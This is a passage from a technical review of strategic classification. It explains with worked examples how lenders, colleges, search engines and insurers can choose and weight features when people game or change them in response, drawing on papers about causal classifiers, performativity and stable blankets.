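| Repayment among people with a low recorded income | 35% | 35% |
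| Gap between the two | 30 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy of the income-only classifier | 65% | 57.5% |

Honest records from before the lender published its rule show that income raises repayment by 30 points. If the gap in the new records is smaller, some of the reports must be false, and the shortfall gives their share:

share of high-income reports that are false = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

Here τ is the apparent effect of income in the new records. The other two terms come from the honest records, where τ′ is the effect of income for people like those who now report a high income and δ′ is the effect for people like those who report a low one. In the example, τ′ and δ′ are both 30 points, so the share is (30 − 20)/30, or a third. The true share is also a third, since a quarter of all applicants lied and three-quarters now report a high income.

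The formula assumes that nobody with a high income reports a low one, and that income has the same effect in both sets of records for people who are otherwise alike. It also assumes that no hidden variable is tied to both income and repayment, which is a strong assumption in lending. In the earlier case where income and status were already linked, the gap in the old records is 60 points. If half of the low earners really find better-paid work, the gap falls to 50 points, and the formula gives a false-report share of one-sixth even though nobody has lied.

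A lender also doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so it would need some other effect of income that it can observe for everyone. Zapzalka and colleagues advise using whichever variable income affects most, because a weak effect makes the estimate very imprecise. Their method did better than the alternatives they tried, including a standard detector of unusual records, on both partly simulated data and real Medicare data. But it estimates only a rate, so no one could use it to judge a single record. The government can use it to decide which insurers to audit, and a lender could use it on brokers who each submit hundreds of applications.

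### When studying and cheating raise the same score

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object to dividing features into causal and non-causal. They argue that people can rarely set an observed feature directly and instead act on things the decision-maker doesn't see. A student who wants a higher exam score can study or pay somebody else to sit the exam. Studying adds knowledge, which also helps the student at college, while hiring an impostor affects only the score. Since both actions change the score, the researchers think it is sometimes meaningless to ask whether the score is causal.

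Under the definitions used so far, knowledge is the cause and the score is a proxy. But this doesn't help much, because neither lemma then describes what happens. Lemma 1 assumes that students keep their old outcomes, which is false for those who study, and Lemma 2 assumes that they get new ones, which is false for those who cheat. Recorded income has the same problem. If every low earner becomes a high earner on paper, and a share *r* of them, typical of the group, really earn more, then 50 + 15*r* percent of all applicants repay. The lender would have to know *r* to forecast repayment correctly, and its own rule may affect *r*.

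Xie and colleagues model this choice without labelling features. They assume that every unqualified person either cheats or tries to improve. Someone who cheats takes on the features of a randomly chosen qualified person but remains unqualified. In their lending example, an applicant buys a stolen identity without knowing whose it will be. The decision-maker detects the cheating with probability ε. Someone who tries to improve becomes qualified with probability *q*, and otherwise gets a somewhat better score but stays unqualified. People know these odds and their own costs when they choose, but they don't know what score they will get.

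Raising the admission threshold can make cheating more likely to succeed than trying to improve. Suppose a qualified person passes 80 percent of the time, as does an undetected cheat, and someone who has tried and failed to improve passes 40 percent of the time. Half of all attempts to improve succeed, and the college detects 30 percent of cheats. Cheating then leads to admission 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8), and trying to improve does so 60 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). If the college raises its threshold and the two pass rates drop to 50 and 10 percent, cheating leads to admission 35 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and trying to improve does so 30 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1).

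So a stricter rule can push people towards cheating, whereas in the earlier examples it pushed them towards real improvement. Xie and colleagues prove that if *q* and ε add up to at least 1, the share of cheats keeps rising as the threshold rises. If they add up to less, the share rises to a peak and then falls. They also prove that the best threshold is lower than the one a naive decision-maker would choose, provided that attempts to improve succeed often enough and that, at some threshold, cheats make up no more than half of the unqualified.

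In a simulation with real American credit scores and assumed costs and odds, a lender that anticipated applicants' responses set lower thresholds than one that didn't. This reduced the predicted share of cheats among unqualified applicants from 33 to 21 percent for white people and from 51 to 28 percent for Black people. The advice to be strict is therefore most reliable where faking is difficult.

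### When people move to where records are thin

Even real changes cause trouble if they take people to feature values that the lender knows little about. Lemma 2 is about the true repayment rate at each income, and a lender has only an estimate of it. Kühne and colleagues separate the two. Let f be the true average outcome given the causal features, and let f + Δ be the function that the lender fitted, so that Δ is its mistake at each value. In environment e, the expected squared error is

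R_e(f + Δ) = R_e(f) + E_e[Δ²]

The first term on the right is the error a lender would make even if it knew f exactly. The second is the average squared difference between the fitted function and f, measured at the values people have after they respond. This second term can be large even if the fitted function was accurate for nearly everyone in the old records.

In their nonlinear simulation, the first term was 0.16 throughout, so the gradual rise in the causal predictor's error came entirely from the second.

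Applicants can exploit a lender's mistakes without knowing where they are. They look for feature values that win approval, and those include the values where the lender's estimate is too high. Suppose refused applicants can reach five unusual combinations of wages and self-employed income. The true repayment rate at each is 45 percent, and the lender approves any combination at which more than half of past borrowers repaid. If the lender has ten past borrowers for each combination, each has a 26 percent chance of being approved by mistake, and the chance that at least one of the five is approved is 78 percent. If one is approved, everyone who wants a loan can move to it, and most of them will default. With a thousand past borrowers for each combination, the chance of any such mistake is below 1 percent.

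More records help only if they cover the values that people move to. Beyond the range of the old records, the lender has to assume how the relation continues, a problem that Kühne and colleagues leave aside. The need for this assumption weakens the case for calling covariate shift the milder kind of shift.

### Learning from people's responses

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tackle the problem by collecting new records as people respond. Their algorithm doesn't produce a causal classifier. It keeps the proxies, and uses its knowledge of which features are causes to predict how each person's outcome will change. The decision-maker must know that list of causes in advance, along with the cost of every change, and must have some records from before anyone responded. The algorithm then runs in rounds:

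1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the causal features and the original proxies, which stand in for the hidden cause.
2. For each candidate classifier, work out where everyone in the original records would move. Predict the outcomes of those who move from their new causal features and their old proxies. Those who stay put keep their recorded outcomes.
3. Publish the classifier that does best on these predicted outcomes.
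4. Collect the features and outcomes of people who have responded to it. Since they may have gamed their proxies, replace these with an estimate of the original values.
5. Add the corrected records to the earlier ones and repeat.

The example with one cause and one proxy shows why the second step combines new causes with old proxies. A low earner without a degree who gets both a degree and a high income has a 45 percent chance of repaying, the same as other high earners who started without degrees. A model that used the new degree in its prediction would predict 85 percent.

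The estimate in the fourth step uses the paths people take in response to the classifier. With a linear classifier and the assumed difficulty of changing features, everyone who moves goes straight to the decision boundary and can cover only a limited distance. The people now at a given point must therefore have started on a short line that ends there. The algorithm averages the proxy values along this line, giving more weight to places where the original records were dense.

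An optional step favors classifiers that lead people into regions with few records, so the decision-maker can learn what happens there. This exploration lowers accuracy in the first rounds and raises it later.

In one of their artificial examples, a feature is a true cause of the outcome but still a bad one to reward. Good outcomes occur only in a small region, so people who change the feature too much turn from good risks into bad ones. The best classifier uses only the proxy, because people can game a proxy without harming their own outcomes. The algorithm finds this solution after some rounds, while ordinary training is right only half the time.

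### The tests on card fraud and spam

For larger tests, Horowitz and Rosenfeld used data on card transactions by European cardholders in September 2013 and on 7,076 social network users, some of them spammers. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions were fraudulent, so they generated artificial frauds to balance the sample.

Neither dataset shows how people would respond to a classifier, so the researchers simulated both the responses and the outcomes. In the fraud data, they designated six features as causes and hid sixteen others from the classifier. In the spam data, they designated three and hid twelve. They fitted a function of the causes and hidden features to the real labels and used it to generate every outcome. They made proxies by scrambling a few of the hidden features together. The simulated people followed the best-response formula. Their costs grew with the square of the distance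 they moved and were set at a level that led about half of them to move in the first round.

They also altered the spam data so that increasing one causal feature helps up to a certain point and does harm beyond it. This reversal changed the labels of only about 5 percent of the original records, so a learner could easily miss it until people began responding to the classifier.

The table shows accuracy after people respond, averaged over 15 random splits of the data. The methods that retrain did so for ten rounds.

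| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training that ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Retraining on the latest round, all features | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Retraining on all rounds so far, all features | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Retraining on all rounds so far, causal features only | 63.6% | 79.1% |
| Anticipating responses but assuming that outcomes stay fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm | 86.6% | 92.4% |
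| The same algorithm with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary training if nobody responded | 77.5% | 91.2% |

The causal classifier came last on fraud, behind a method that ignored responses. The closest comparison is with the method that retrained on the same rounds but used every feature. Compared with that method, dropping the proxies lowered the score by eight points on fraud and barely changed it on spam.

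On spam, the causal classifier beat ordinary training by about nine points when the researchers halved the cost of changing features, but was about two points worse when they quadrupled it. On fraud, it was behind at every cost they tried.

These results don't contradict Lemma 2, because nothing in the design makes the hidden features independent of the causal ones, as the lemma requires. The causal classifier was also trained only on past responses, without anticipating the next ones, so nothing in its training favored a stricter threshold. The researchers didn't include a version of the algorithm restricted to causal features, which would have shown how much of the algorithm's lead came from the proxies and how much from anticipation.

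Much of the gain on fraud came from changing people's outcomes. With exploration, the algorithm led 13.8 percent of people to turn a bad outcome into a good one, compared with at most 1.6 percent for the methods above it in the table. These changes took effort. People's average benefit minus cost, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.65 under the algorithm and 0.25 under ordinary training.

In the spam experiment, the method that assumed fixed outcomes had a predicted accuracy of 91.2 percent but an actual accuracy of 84.0 percent. The difference comes from the 7.2 percent of people whose outcomes worsened because of how they responded to the classifier. Under the algorithm, this share was only 0.1 percent. Under the causal classifier it was 1.1 percent, yet accuracy was about eight points lower than predicted, so most of that gap had another cause.

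The researchers then gave the algorithm wrong labels, marking some causes as proxies and some proxies as causes. Accuracy fell slowly as mistakes increased. Even with every feature mislabelled, the algorithm did about as well on fraud as the method that assumes fixed outcomes, and better on spam. When they removed the same features instead of mislabelling them, accuracy dropped sharply. A causal classifier has to remove every feature labelled a proxy, so it may be more vulnerable to labelling mistakes than this algorithm.

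The simulated people responded exactly as the algorithm assumed, which must have helped it. Participants in the Kenyan experiment only loosely followed the same sort of formula. An algorithm that wrongly estimates where people started will also wrongly estimate their original proxies.

### When the decision changes the outcome

A lender usually also sets an interest rate, which can make default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study such cases, where the prediction affects the outcome, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this effect "outcome performativity".

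Suppose the lender once charged everyone the same rate, and 65 percent of high earners and 35 percent of low earners repaid. It now charges low earners more, which lowers their repayment rate by 10 percentage points, to 25 percent. No one's features have changed, and income is as much a cause of repayment as before. If the lender refits its model to these records, it will conclude that low earners are riskier than it thought and may raise their rate again.

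Using only causal features gives no protection here. Lemma 2 and the guarantees of Kühne and colleagues all assume that the outcome's equation stays fixed, but the lender has changed it.

For an outcome that is an amount, the simplest version of the model is

Y = g(x) + αŷ + noise

Here Y is what an applicant repays, x is the features (all causes), and ŷ is the lender's prediction. α measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, for instance because applicants with better predictions get lower rates. If the lender fits a forecast while one model sets the rates and then uses another model to set them, the forecast's expected squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

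In the earlier numerical example, the expected squared error stayed at 250,000. If α is 0.5 and the new model's predictions typically differ from the old ones by 400, the error rises to 290,000. If the two models agree, it doesn't rise. A lender whose refits have settled on one model may therefore not notice this effect until it decides to set rates differently.

Existing customers may also be a poor guide to future ones when both react to predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how far the two groups can diverge. In their worst case, the people in the records behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks better than it is. They find that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it, though retraining on records that predictions have already distorted can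 tighten the bounds.

### Separating the effect of the rate from the effect of income

Even when the model changes, the average outcome for people with features x who receive the prediction ŷ stays the same. In effect, the interest rate is one more cause of repayment, so the lender can record its past predictions and use them as an input. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions".

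Recording the predictions is often not enough. In the example, every low earner paid the higher rate and every high earner the lower one, so the lender can't tell how much of the difference in repayment comes from income and how much from the rate. More records like these wouldn't help, because each kind of applicant would still appear with only one prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the features fully determine the prediction, unless the lender can assume something more about how features and predictions affect the outcome.

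Randomness in the predictions is the most direct solution. If some low earners get the lower rate by chance, the lender can compare them with those who don't. But the lender learns only about rates that each kind of applicant had some chance of getting, and the researchers note that regulation currently stops lenders from assigning rates at random.

A complicated prediction model can help the lender find α if the direct effect of the features is simpler. Suppose the direct effect of income on repayment is a straight line, while the lender's predictions follow a curve. Any curve in the repayments must then come from the rate, and the lender can work out α from its size. The lender has to know beforehand that the direct effect is a straight line, because a curved direct effect could produce the same records even if the rate had no effect.

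Many lenders sort applicants into a few bands, each with its own rate. They can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, who are nearly alike but pay different rates. This gives the effect of the rate near the cut-off. To apply that estimate elsewhere, they must assume that the rate has the same effect at every income.

Strategic responses complicate the comparison, because people who raise their incomes to get a better rate stop right at the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that predictions don't affect anyone's features. If these people really earn more and have the same mix of statuses as those already there, the comparison still works. If some of them have only faked their incomes, they will default more often than others near the cut-off despite paying the lower rate, and the lender will underestimate the harm that high rates do.

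The researchers tested the approach on American census data and simulated the effects of the predictions. They fitted a model to outcomes under one predictor and tried it under a very different one. When the first predictor was a linear function of the features, adding its predictions as an input made the results worse. In the fitted model, the outcome depended entirely on the prediction, so the model failed when the predictions changed. When the researchers added a little noise to the first predictor, made it somewhat nonlinear, or rounded its output, the same approach was as accurate as a model trained under the new predictor. With limited data, errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

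## How much accuracy does dropping the proxies cost?

Using only causal features lowers accuracy even when applicants report their features honestly and the lender's decision doesn't affect repayment. In the example with one cause and one proxy, accuracy fell by five percentage points. The lender benefits from dropping the degree only if enough people go on to game it. Góis and colleagues work out both the loss and the benefit for outcomes that stay uncertain at every income, where no threshold can remove all error.

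### Three parts of the loss

They judge forecasts by cross-entropy loss, which in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability the lender gave to what actually happened. An 80 percent forecast of repayment has a loss of 0.32 bits if the applicant repays and 2.32 bits if the applicant defaults. A lender that forecasts 50 percent for everybody has a loss of exactly 1 bit per applicant.

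Let g be an applicant's true chance of repaying, given both income and status. Let f be the forecast that the lender fitted to its old records, and let f* be the best forecast it could make from the same features once people have responded. The average loss after the response is

E[KL(g ‖ f*)] + E[g log(f*/f) + (1 − g) log((1 − f*)/(1 − f))] + E[H(g)]

The first term, KL(g ‖ f*), is the extra loss from forecasting f* when the true chance is g. This loss arises because the lender can't see status, even if it makes the best use of what it does see. The middle term is the transfer error mentioned earlier, which arises when the lender still uses f. H(g) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the applicant's status and the repayment equation.

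The table gives these three parts, in bits, for the example with one cause and one proxy. As before, the people who get degrees are typical of those without degrees.

| Features used and response | Missing information | Transfer error | Irreducible uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and degree, nobody has responded | 0.08 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Income and degree, half of non-graduates now have degrees | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
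| Income and degree, everyone has a degree | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Income only, however many people respond | 0.21 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

At first, using the degree improves the lender's forecast by 0.13 bits, because it helps predict an applicant's status. As more people get degrees, the degree predicts status less well, so even the best forecast gets worse. The lender's old repayment rates also become wrong, which adds the transfer error. By the time everyone has a degree, the lender would do better to forecast 50 percent for everyone than to keep using the old rates.

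By Lemma 2, the income-only forecast has no transfer error as long as status is independent of income. From the start, though, the lender loses the information that degrees carried about status.

In these figures, the forecast that uses degrees is more accurate than the one that doesn't until about 48 percent of non-graduates have got a degree. When we counted wrong approvals and refusals instead, it was more accurate only until 25 percent had. A lender that sets interest rates could therefore have good reason to treat the same proxy differently from a lender that only approves or refuses loans.

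### A ceiling on one loss but not the other

Theorem 5.2 shows that a causal classifier's total loss is at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H(U) is the entropy of the hidden cause and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left in the outcome. The bound follows because the missing information equals the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the hidden cause, given the causal features, which can't exceed H(U). For an all-feature classifier, the missing information is no greater on the same data, but the transfer error has no upper limit.

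In the example, the upper bound on loss is too high to be useful in practice. Status is split evenly, so H(U) is 1 bit and the bound is at least 1.72 bits, while forecasting 50 percent for everybody guarantees a loss of 1 bit. The theorem's claim that the other classifier's loss has no upper bound is more informative.

To show how its loss can grow, Góis and colleagues consider a lender that approves anyone whose forecast is at least τ. People who move stop where the forecast is exactly τ, so if their true chance of repaying averages ḡ, their transfer error includes the term

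−(1 − ḡ) log(1 − τ)

This term grows without limit as τ approaches 1 if some movers might default. Suppose people reach the boundary by changing only a proxy, and each still has a 40 percent chance of repaying. The transfer error per mover is 0.12 bits when τ is 60 percent, 1.08 bits at 90 percent and 3.02 bits at 99 percent. With a causal classifier, people who reach a forecast of 99 percent repay 99 percent of the time, so a strict threshold doesn't create this error.

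A larger budget lets more people reach the boundary. So does a proxy that takes less of the budget to change, and people then get there with less change to their causal features, which keeps ḡ low.

However, the 3.02 bits are an average over the people who move. A stricter threshold is farther away, so fewer people can reach it with a fixed budget, and the total transfer error may shrink even as the error per mover grows. The total can grow without limit only if enough people can still reach the threshold. The result also depends on the loss used. The share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100 percent, and a lender that never forecasts below 5 or above 95 percent can't lose more than 4.3 bits on any applicant.

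### Cheap proxies and expensive ones

Góis and colleagues then simulated the trade-off with one causal feature and one proxy. They fitted a standard logistic regression to data from before anyone responded, once with both features and once with the causal feature alone, and compared the losses after people responded. In one set of runs, they varied people's budget and the width of the region in which the hidden cause affects the outcome. The causal classifier had the lower loss when both were large.

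A large budget was not enough to produce the severe transfer errors that the theorem allows. For those, the researchers also had to make the proxy cheap to change. They used the cost

c(x, x′) = √(μ_s · (change in proxy)² + μ_c · (change in cause)²)

where μ_s and μ_c set how costly each feature is to change.

Under this cost, a person facing a linear score changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the score divided by its μ. Suppose the cause has three times the proxy's weight. If the two are equally costly to change, the proxy accounts for 10 percent of the score increase among people who move, and the rest is real improvement. If the proxy's μ is a hundredth of the cause's, the proxy accounts for 92 percent. The classifier is the same in both cases, so whether people mostly improve or mostly game it depends here only on the costs.

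In the simulations, the all-feature classifier did far worse than the causal one when the proxy was much easier to change than the cause. Most of the gap was transfer error, though the all-feature classifier's loss from missing information also rose as the proxy became a weaker sign of the hidden cause. When the cause was much easier to change, neither classifier had any transfer error, since few people changed the proxy, and the all-feature classifier kept a small, steady lead. The irreducible part of the loss hardly changed in either case.

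How much dropping a proxy helps or hurts depends on how much the proxy reveals and how far people can change it. The possible loss can be almost as large as the possible gain. In the lending example, a lender that drops the degree does 0.13 bits worse if nobody games it and 0.15 bits better if everybody does.

The pattern also held in the test with real incomes and ages. But the hidden cause and the repayments in that test were invented, so we can't tell from it how large either gap would be for real borrowers.

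### Less weight instead of none

These comparisons leave out the option of keeping the proxy and correcting for how people are expected to respond. Both classifiers learn from the old records, and the one with the proxy uses it as though nobody would respond. A lender that expects half of the non-graduates to get degrees could lower its forecast for low-earning graduates from 55 percent to 42 and keep its forecast for low earners without degrees at 15, which would shrink the gap between the two groups from 40 points to 27. This correction removes the transfer error from the second row of the table and leaves a loss of 0.89 bits, compared with 0.94 for the uncorrected forecast and 0.93 for income alone.

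That calculation takes the number of new graduates as given, but it would itself depend on how much a degree counts. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let the response vary with the weight. One of their examples is a search engine that wants to rank each website by its relevance, η. It sees only a measure x, based on the site's text, which the owner can inflate. The engine sets the ranking at βx plus a constant. An owner who inflates x pays a cost of

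(x − η)² / (2mγ)

Here γ is the owner's gaming ability, and m sets how easily everyone can inflate the measure. Each extra unit of x improves the ranking by β, so the owner goes on until one more unit costs β, which happens at

x = η + mβγ

Doubling the weight on the measure therefore doubles the gaming.

Now take the simplest case. Let m be 1, let η and γ be unrelated with a variance of 1 each, and let the engine's constant cancel out average gaming, so that only differences between owners matter. Measuring η and γ from their averages, the engine's error for a site is

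β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

and the expected squared error is β⁴ + (1 − β)². The first part comes from gaming and the second from making too little use of the measure. With a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody responded, the error is 1. With a weight of 0 it is also 1. The sum is smallest where 4β³ = 2(1 − β), which gives a weight of about 0.59 and an error of 0.29.

For other cases, the gaming part becomes k²β⁴, where k is m times the spread of gaming ability divided by the spread of relevance.

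| How open the measure is to gaming (k) | Error with full weight | Error with no weight | Best weight | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

When k exceeds 1, ignoring the measure is better than taking it at face value. This is the comparison that favours causal classifiers. But ignoring the measure is never the best policy. Giving it a small weight β lowers the error by about 2β, while gaming adds only k²β⁴, which is far smaller when β is close to zero. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight stays above zero however easy the measure is to game, and approaches zero only as k grows without limit.

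A designer may find it hard to stick to the best weight, 0.59, because owners then game less and a regression on the resulting data gives a weight of 0.74. A search engine that keeps refitting settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can also make restraint difficult, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit information does worse than rivals that don't. They suggest that a government might have to make everyone underuse it.

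Their conclusion seems to contradict the simulations in which Góis and colleagues found that the best classifier eventually gave the proxy no weight. The models differ in what happens when people respond. Inflating x never makes a website more relevant, so the search engine gains nothing from the website's response. In the simulations, applicants with a large enough budget improve until a strict causal classifier makes no mistakes, so adding the proxy can't improve its accuracy. If repayment stays uncertain and status still matters, as in the lending example, the argument for a small weight applies again.

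The ability to respond can also be worth predicting. A student who is good at preparing for tests may do well at college for the same reason. Frankel and Kartik show that if gaming ability makes up enough of what the designer wants to predict, the designer should give the measure more weight than it would settle at under refitting. In the simplest case above, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of the target.

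### Choosing features by how hard they are to change

With several features, this reasoning favors those that are harder to manipulate, and applying it doesn't require knowing which features cause the outcome. For example, Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

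Differences in people's ability to distort a feature matter more than how hard it is to distort on average. In the model in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019), a feature that everyone distorts equally loses no information, because whoever uses it can subtract the distortion. When people distort it by different amounts, a high value may belong to a good risk or to a skilled manipulator. Ball studies a score that an intermediary such as FICO sends to lenders, who make their own decisions. Lenders would correct for a score that shrank every weight, so the best score underweights some features and overweights others to stay right on average. It underweights a feature more when people's ability to distort it varies more.

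Equal ability to raise a feature is harmless only if the feature can keep rising. A degree can't rise once someone has it, and Frankel and Kartik note that a test score can't rise past the maximum.

Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Feature Selection* that US health insurance officials already consider how hard features are to manipulate when choosing which to use. In 2024, the agency that pays Medicare insurers removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from its payment formula, partly because insurers could record them too freely. It also gave related diabetes diagnoses equal weight. Kaur and colleagues study when an institution should drop features and when it should shrink all the remaining weights with one common penalty (ridge regression), if those are the only changes it can make. They find that dropping features only because they can be manipulated is generally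 a mistake.

An invented example in their model shows why. Two unrelated diagnoses, A and B, predict costs equally well, but A is very easy to inflate.

| | Extra error if the formula keeps A and B, shrunk equally | Extra error if it drops A |
|---|---|---|
| B is as easy to inflate as A | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| Nobody can inflate B | 1.44 | 1.00 |

When both features are easy to inflate, a single penalty suits both, and keeping A helps. When only A is easy to inflate, a penalty strong enough for A wastes the information in B, so the formula does better without A. Dropping A is the best choice in the second row only because the agency can't shrink A by itself. If it could, it would keep A at 16 percent of its normal weight, and the extra error would be 0.77. Kaur and colleagues also recommend dropping a feature when one that is harder to manipulate can replace it. In a case study with real payment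 data and simulated upcoding, their method, which chooses the features and penalty together, kept much of the full formula's accuracy and was considerably more robust.

In their model, every insurer has the same costs, so each patient's score rises by the same amount. An agency that could subtract that amount would not need to drop proxies or shrink their weights, as Ball argues. These cruder tools make sense only if the agency can't make that correction.

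Choosing features by whether they are causal and choosing them by how hard they are to change lead to different decisions about two kinds of feature. Age is a proxy in the credit simulations, but nobody can change it, so a lender using the second criterion should keep it if the law allows it. That criterion also counts against causes that are easy to change. The models of Frankel and Kartik, Ball, and Kaur and colleagues all treat changes as pure distortion, so a lender following them would discount higher earnings even when those earnings really do make people better able to repay.

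### What the lender has to know

In the lending example, suppose the lender must either use the degree as the old records suggest or ignore it. The table shows how the better choice depends on how closely degrees match status.

| Degrees that match status | Accuracy with the degree before anyone responds | Accuracy with income only | Share of non-graduates who must get degrees before the degree stops helping |
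|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 67.5% | 65% | 14% |
| 90% | 70% | 65% | 25% |
| 100% | 75% | 65% | 40% |

Costs and budgets determine how many people will get degrees. Suppose the cost of a degree is spread evenly from 0 to 40,000 among non-graduates, regardless of their status. If approval is worth 8,000 to each of them, 20 percent of them will get a degree. With the 90 percent proxy, the lender is then right 66 percent of the time and should keep using the degree. If approval is worth 12,000, 30 percent will get one, accuracy drops to 64 percent, and income alone is more accurate.

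Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a designer who must commit to one classifier without seeing how people respond. They prove that whenever the assumed relative costs differ from the true ones, there is a population in which a perfect classifier exists under either set of costs, but every classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs is no better than a coin toss under the true ones. This population is a worst case, and the loss of accuracy would be smaller in a typical one. Still, no guarantee can hold for every population if the assumed costs are even slightly wrong.

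They also derive the most that anyone can raise their score. With the cost formula from the simulations, this is the budget multiplied by

√(w_s²/μ_s + w_c²/μ_c)

where w_s and w_c are the weights on the proxy and the cause. With weights of 1 and 3, a budget of 1 and equal costs of 1, a person can add 3.2 points. If μ_s is only 0.01, the figure is 10.4, and without the proxy it is 3. A designer that knows only a range of plausible costs can choose the classifier whose worst result over that range is least bad, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give algorithms for this. The formula also shows which mistakes matter most, since a proxy's weight counts for more the cheaper it might turn out to be.

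A lender can use its old records to measure how informative a proxy is. But if people had no reason to change their behaviour when the records were collected, the lender can't use them to estimate how hard the proxy is to change or how much effort people would put into changing it. Björkegren and colleagues therefore had to pay people in Kenya to change their behaviour to estimate these.

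## Are the direct causes the best features to use?

A lender that chooses features by how hard they are to change would keep age, although age is only a proxy. The same reasoning can also favour proxies that the outcome causes. Loan applications contain few of these, because repayment comes after the decision. They are common when the task is to detect an outcome that already exists.

### An effect that nobody can fake

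Suppose an agency pays compensation to former miners who have a lung disease. Half of the claimants spent many years underground, and 60 percent of this group have the disease, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The agency also has a chest scan and a questionnaire about breathlessness. Both are effects of the disease, and each gives the right answer for 90 percent of people with the disease and 90 percent of people without it. Claimants can write what they like on the questionnaire, but they can't change the scan. (These numbers are invented.)

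| Features used | Accuracy before anyone responds | Accuracy once everyone reports breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Years underground | 70% | 70% |
| Years underground and questionnaire | 90% | 40% |
| Years underground and scan | 90% | 90% |

The classifier that uses only the cause is steady, but it is wrong about three claimants in ten. Adding the questionnaire helps until people game it, and then the agency compensates everyone, although only 40 percent are ill. Adding the scan helps just as much, and the improvement lasts. Bayes' rule shows why:

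P(disease | years, scan) = P(disease | years) · P(scan | disease) / P(scan | years)

The terms on the right stay the same when claimants give false answers on the questionnaire or when the number with long careers changes. Years underground and the scan therefore form an invariant set. Years underground alone also form one, but the two features together predict who is ill much better.

### Building the stable blanket

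With more features, some of which affect each other, it is harder to see which effects are safe. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced a set called the stable blanket to settle this. Kühne and colleagues illustrate it with a graph of five features and an outcome Y:

X₂ → X₁, X₁ → Y, X₂ → Y, Y → X₃, Y → X₄, X₂ → X₄, X₄ → X₅

People can change X₁ and X₄ directly. The stable blanket takes four steps to build:

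1. Take the direct causes of the outcome, X₁ and X₂. X₁ stays in even though people can change it, because the outcome changes with it.
2. Rule out the direct effects of the outcome that people can change, and everything downstream of them. This removes X₄ and also X₅, which nobody can set directly but which moves when X₄ does.
3. Add the direct effects that are left, here X₃.
4. Add any other direct causes of those remaining effects. X₃ has none.

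The stable blanket is therefore X₁, X₂ and X₃.

The last step matters in the mining example if smoking also clouds a scan. Suppose smoking doesn't cause this disease, but claimants can start smoking. A cloudy scan then becomes weaker evidence of disease as more claimants smoke. But among claimants with the same career length and smoking status, a cloudy scan is as strong evidence of disease as before. The agency therefore has to include smoking as a feature to keep the relation stable, even though smoking is neither a cause nor an effect of the disease.

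The stable blanket ranges from the whole Markov blanket (the best set for predicting in a single environment) when people can't change any feature, to only the direct causes when they can change every feature. A causal classifier is thus the cautious choice for a decision-maker who thinks people can manipulate every effect of the outcome.

The decision-maker can usually work from a graph of how things were before anyone responded. People may later use more information when they change a feature, for instance by looking at X₁ and X₃ before they set X₄. Kühne and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that the stable blanket still stays the same, as long as the new links create no loops and people don't start to base their changes on the outcome or on any feature that step 2 rules out. These conditions are reasonable for a form that people fill in once, but less so if people can change one feature, see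 how the system reacts and then change another.

### Comparing the stable blanket with the causes alone

Let f_SB be the predictor that gives each person the average outcome among people with the same values of the stable blanket, and let R_e be the expected loss in environment e. The loss can be squared error or any other loss for which the true average is the best forecast. Lemma 2 is that

R_e(f_SB) ≤ R_e(f)

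for every environment people can bring about, and for every predictor f that avoids the features ruled out in step 2. The proof combines two facts. Once we know the stable blanket, the other permitted features tell us nothing more about the outcome. And the relation between the stable blanket and the outcome is the same in every environment. So f_SB is the best forecast from all the permitted features wherever people move. The direct causes are among those features, so a predictor based on them can't do better in any environment.

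People may respond differently to the two predictors, so comparing their losses in each environment doesn't yet settle which one to publish. Theorem 3 covers two kinds of response. In one, an adversary picks the environment where the published predictor's loss is largest. Since f_SB's loss is no higher than the causal predictor's in any environment, its largest loss is no higher either.

The theorem also covers people who want a high forecast (or a low one) and weigh it against the cost of changing their features. In any environment, both predictors have the same average forecast, because each average equals the average outcome there. People who care about the average forecast minus their costs therefore choose the same environment under both predictors, and by Lemma 2, f_SB does at least as well in it as the other predictor.

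That second case fits an insurer whose premium rises in proportion to the forecast, but not a lender that only approves or refuses. The lender's applicants care whether their forecast clears a threshold, and two predictors with the same average forecast can put different numbers of people over it.

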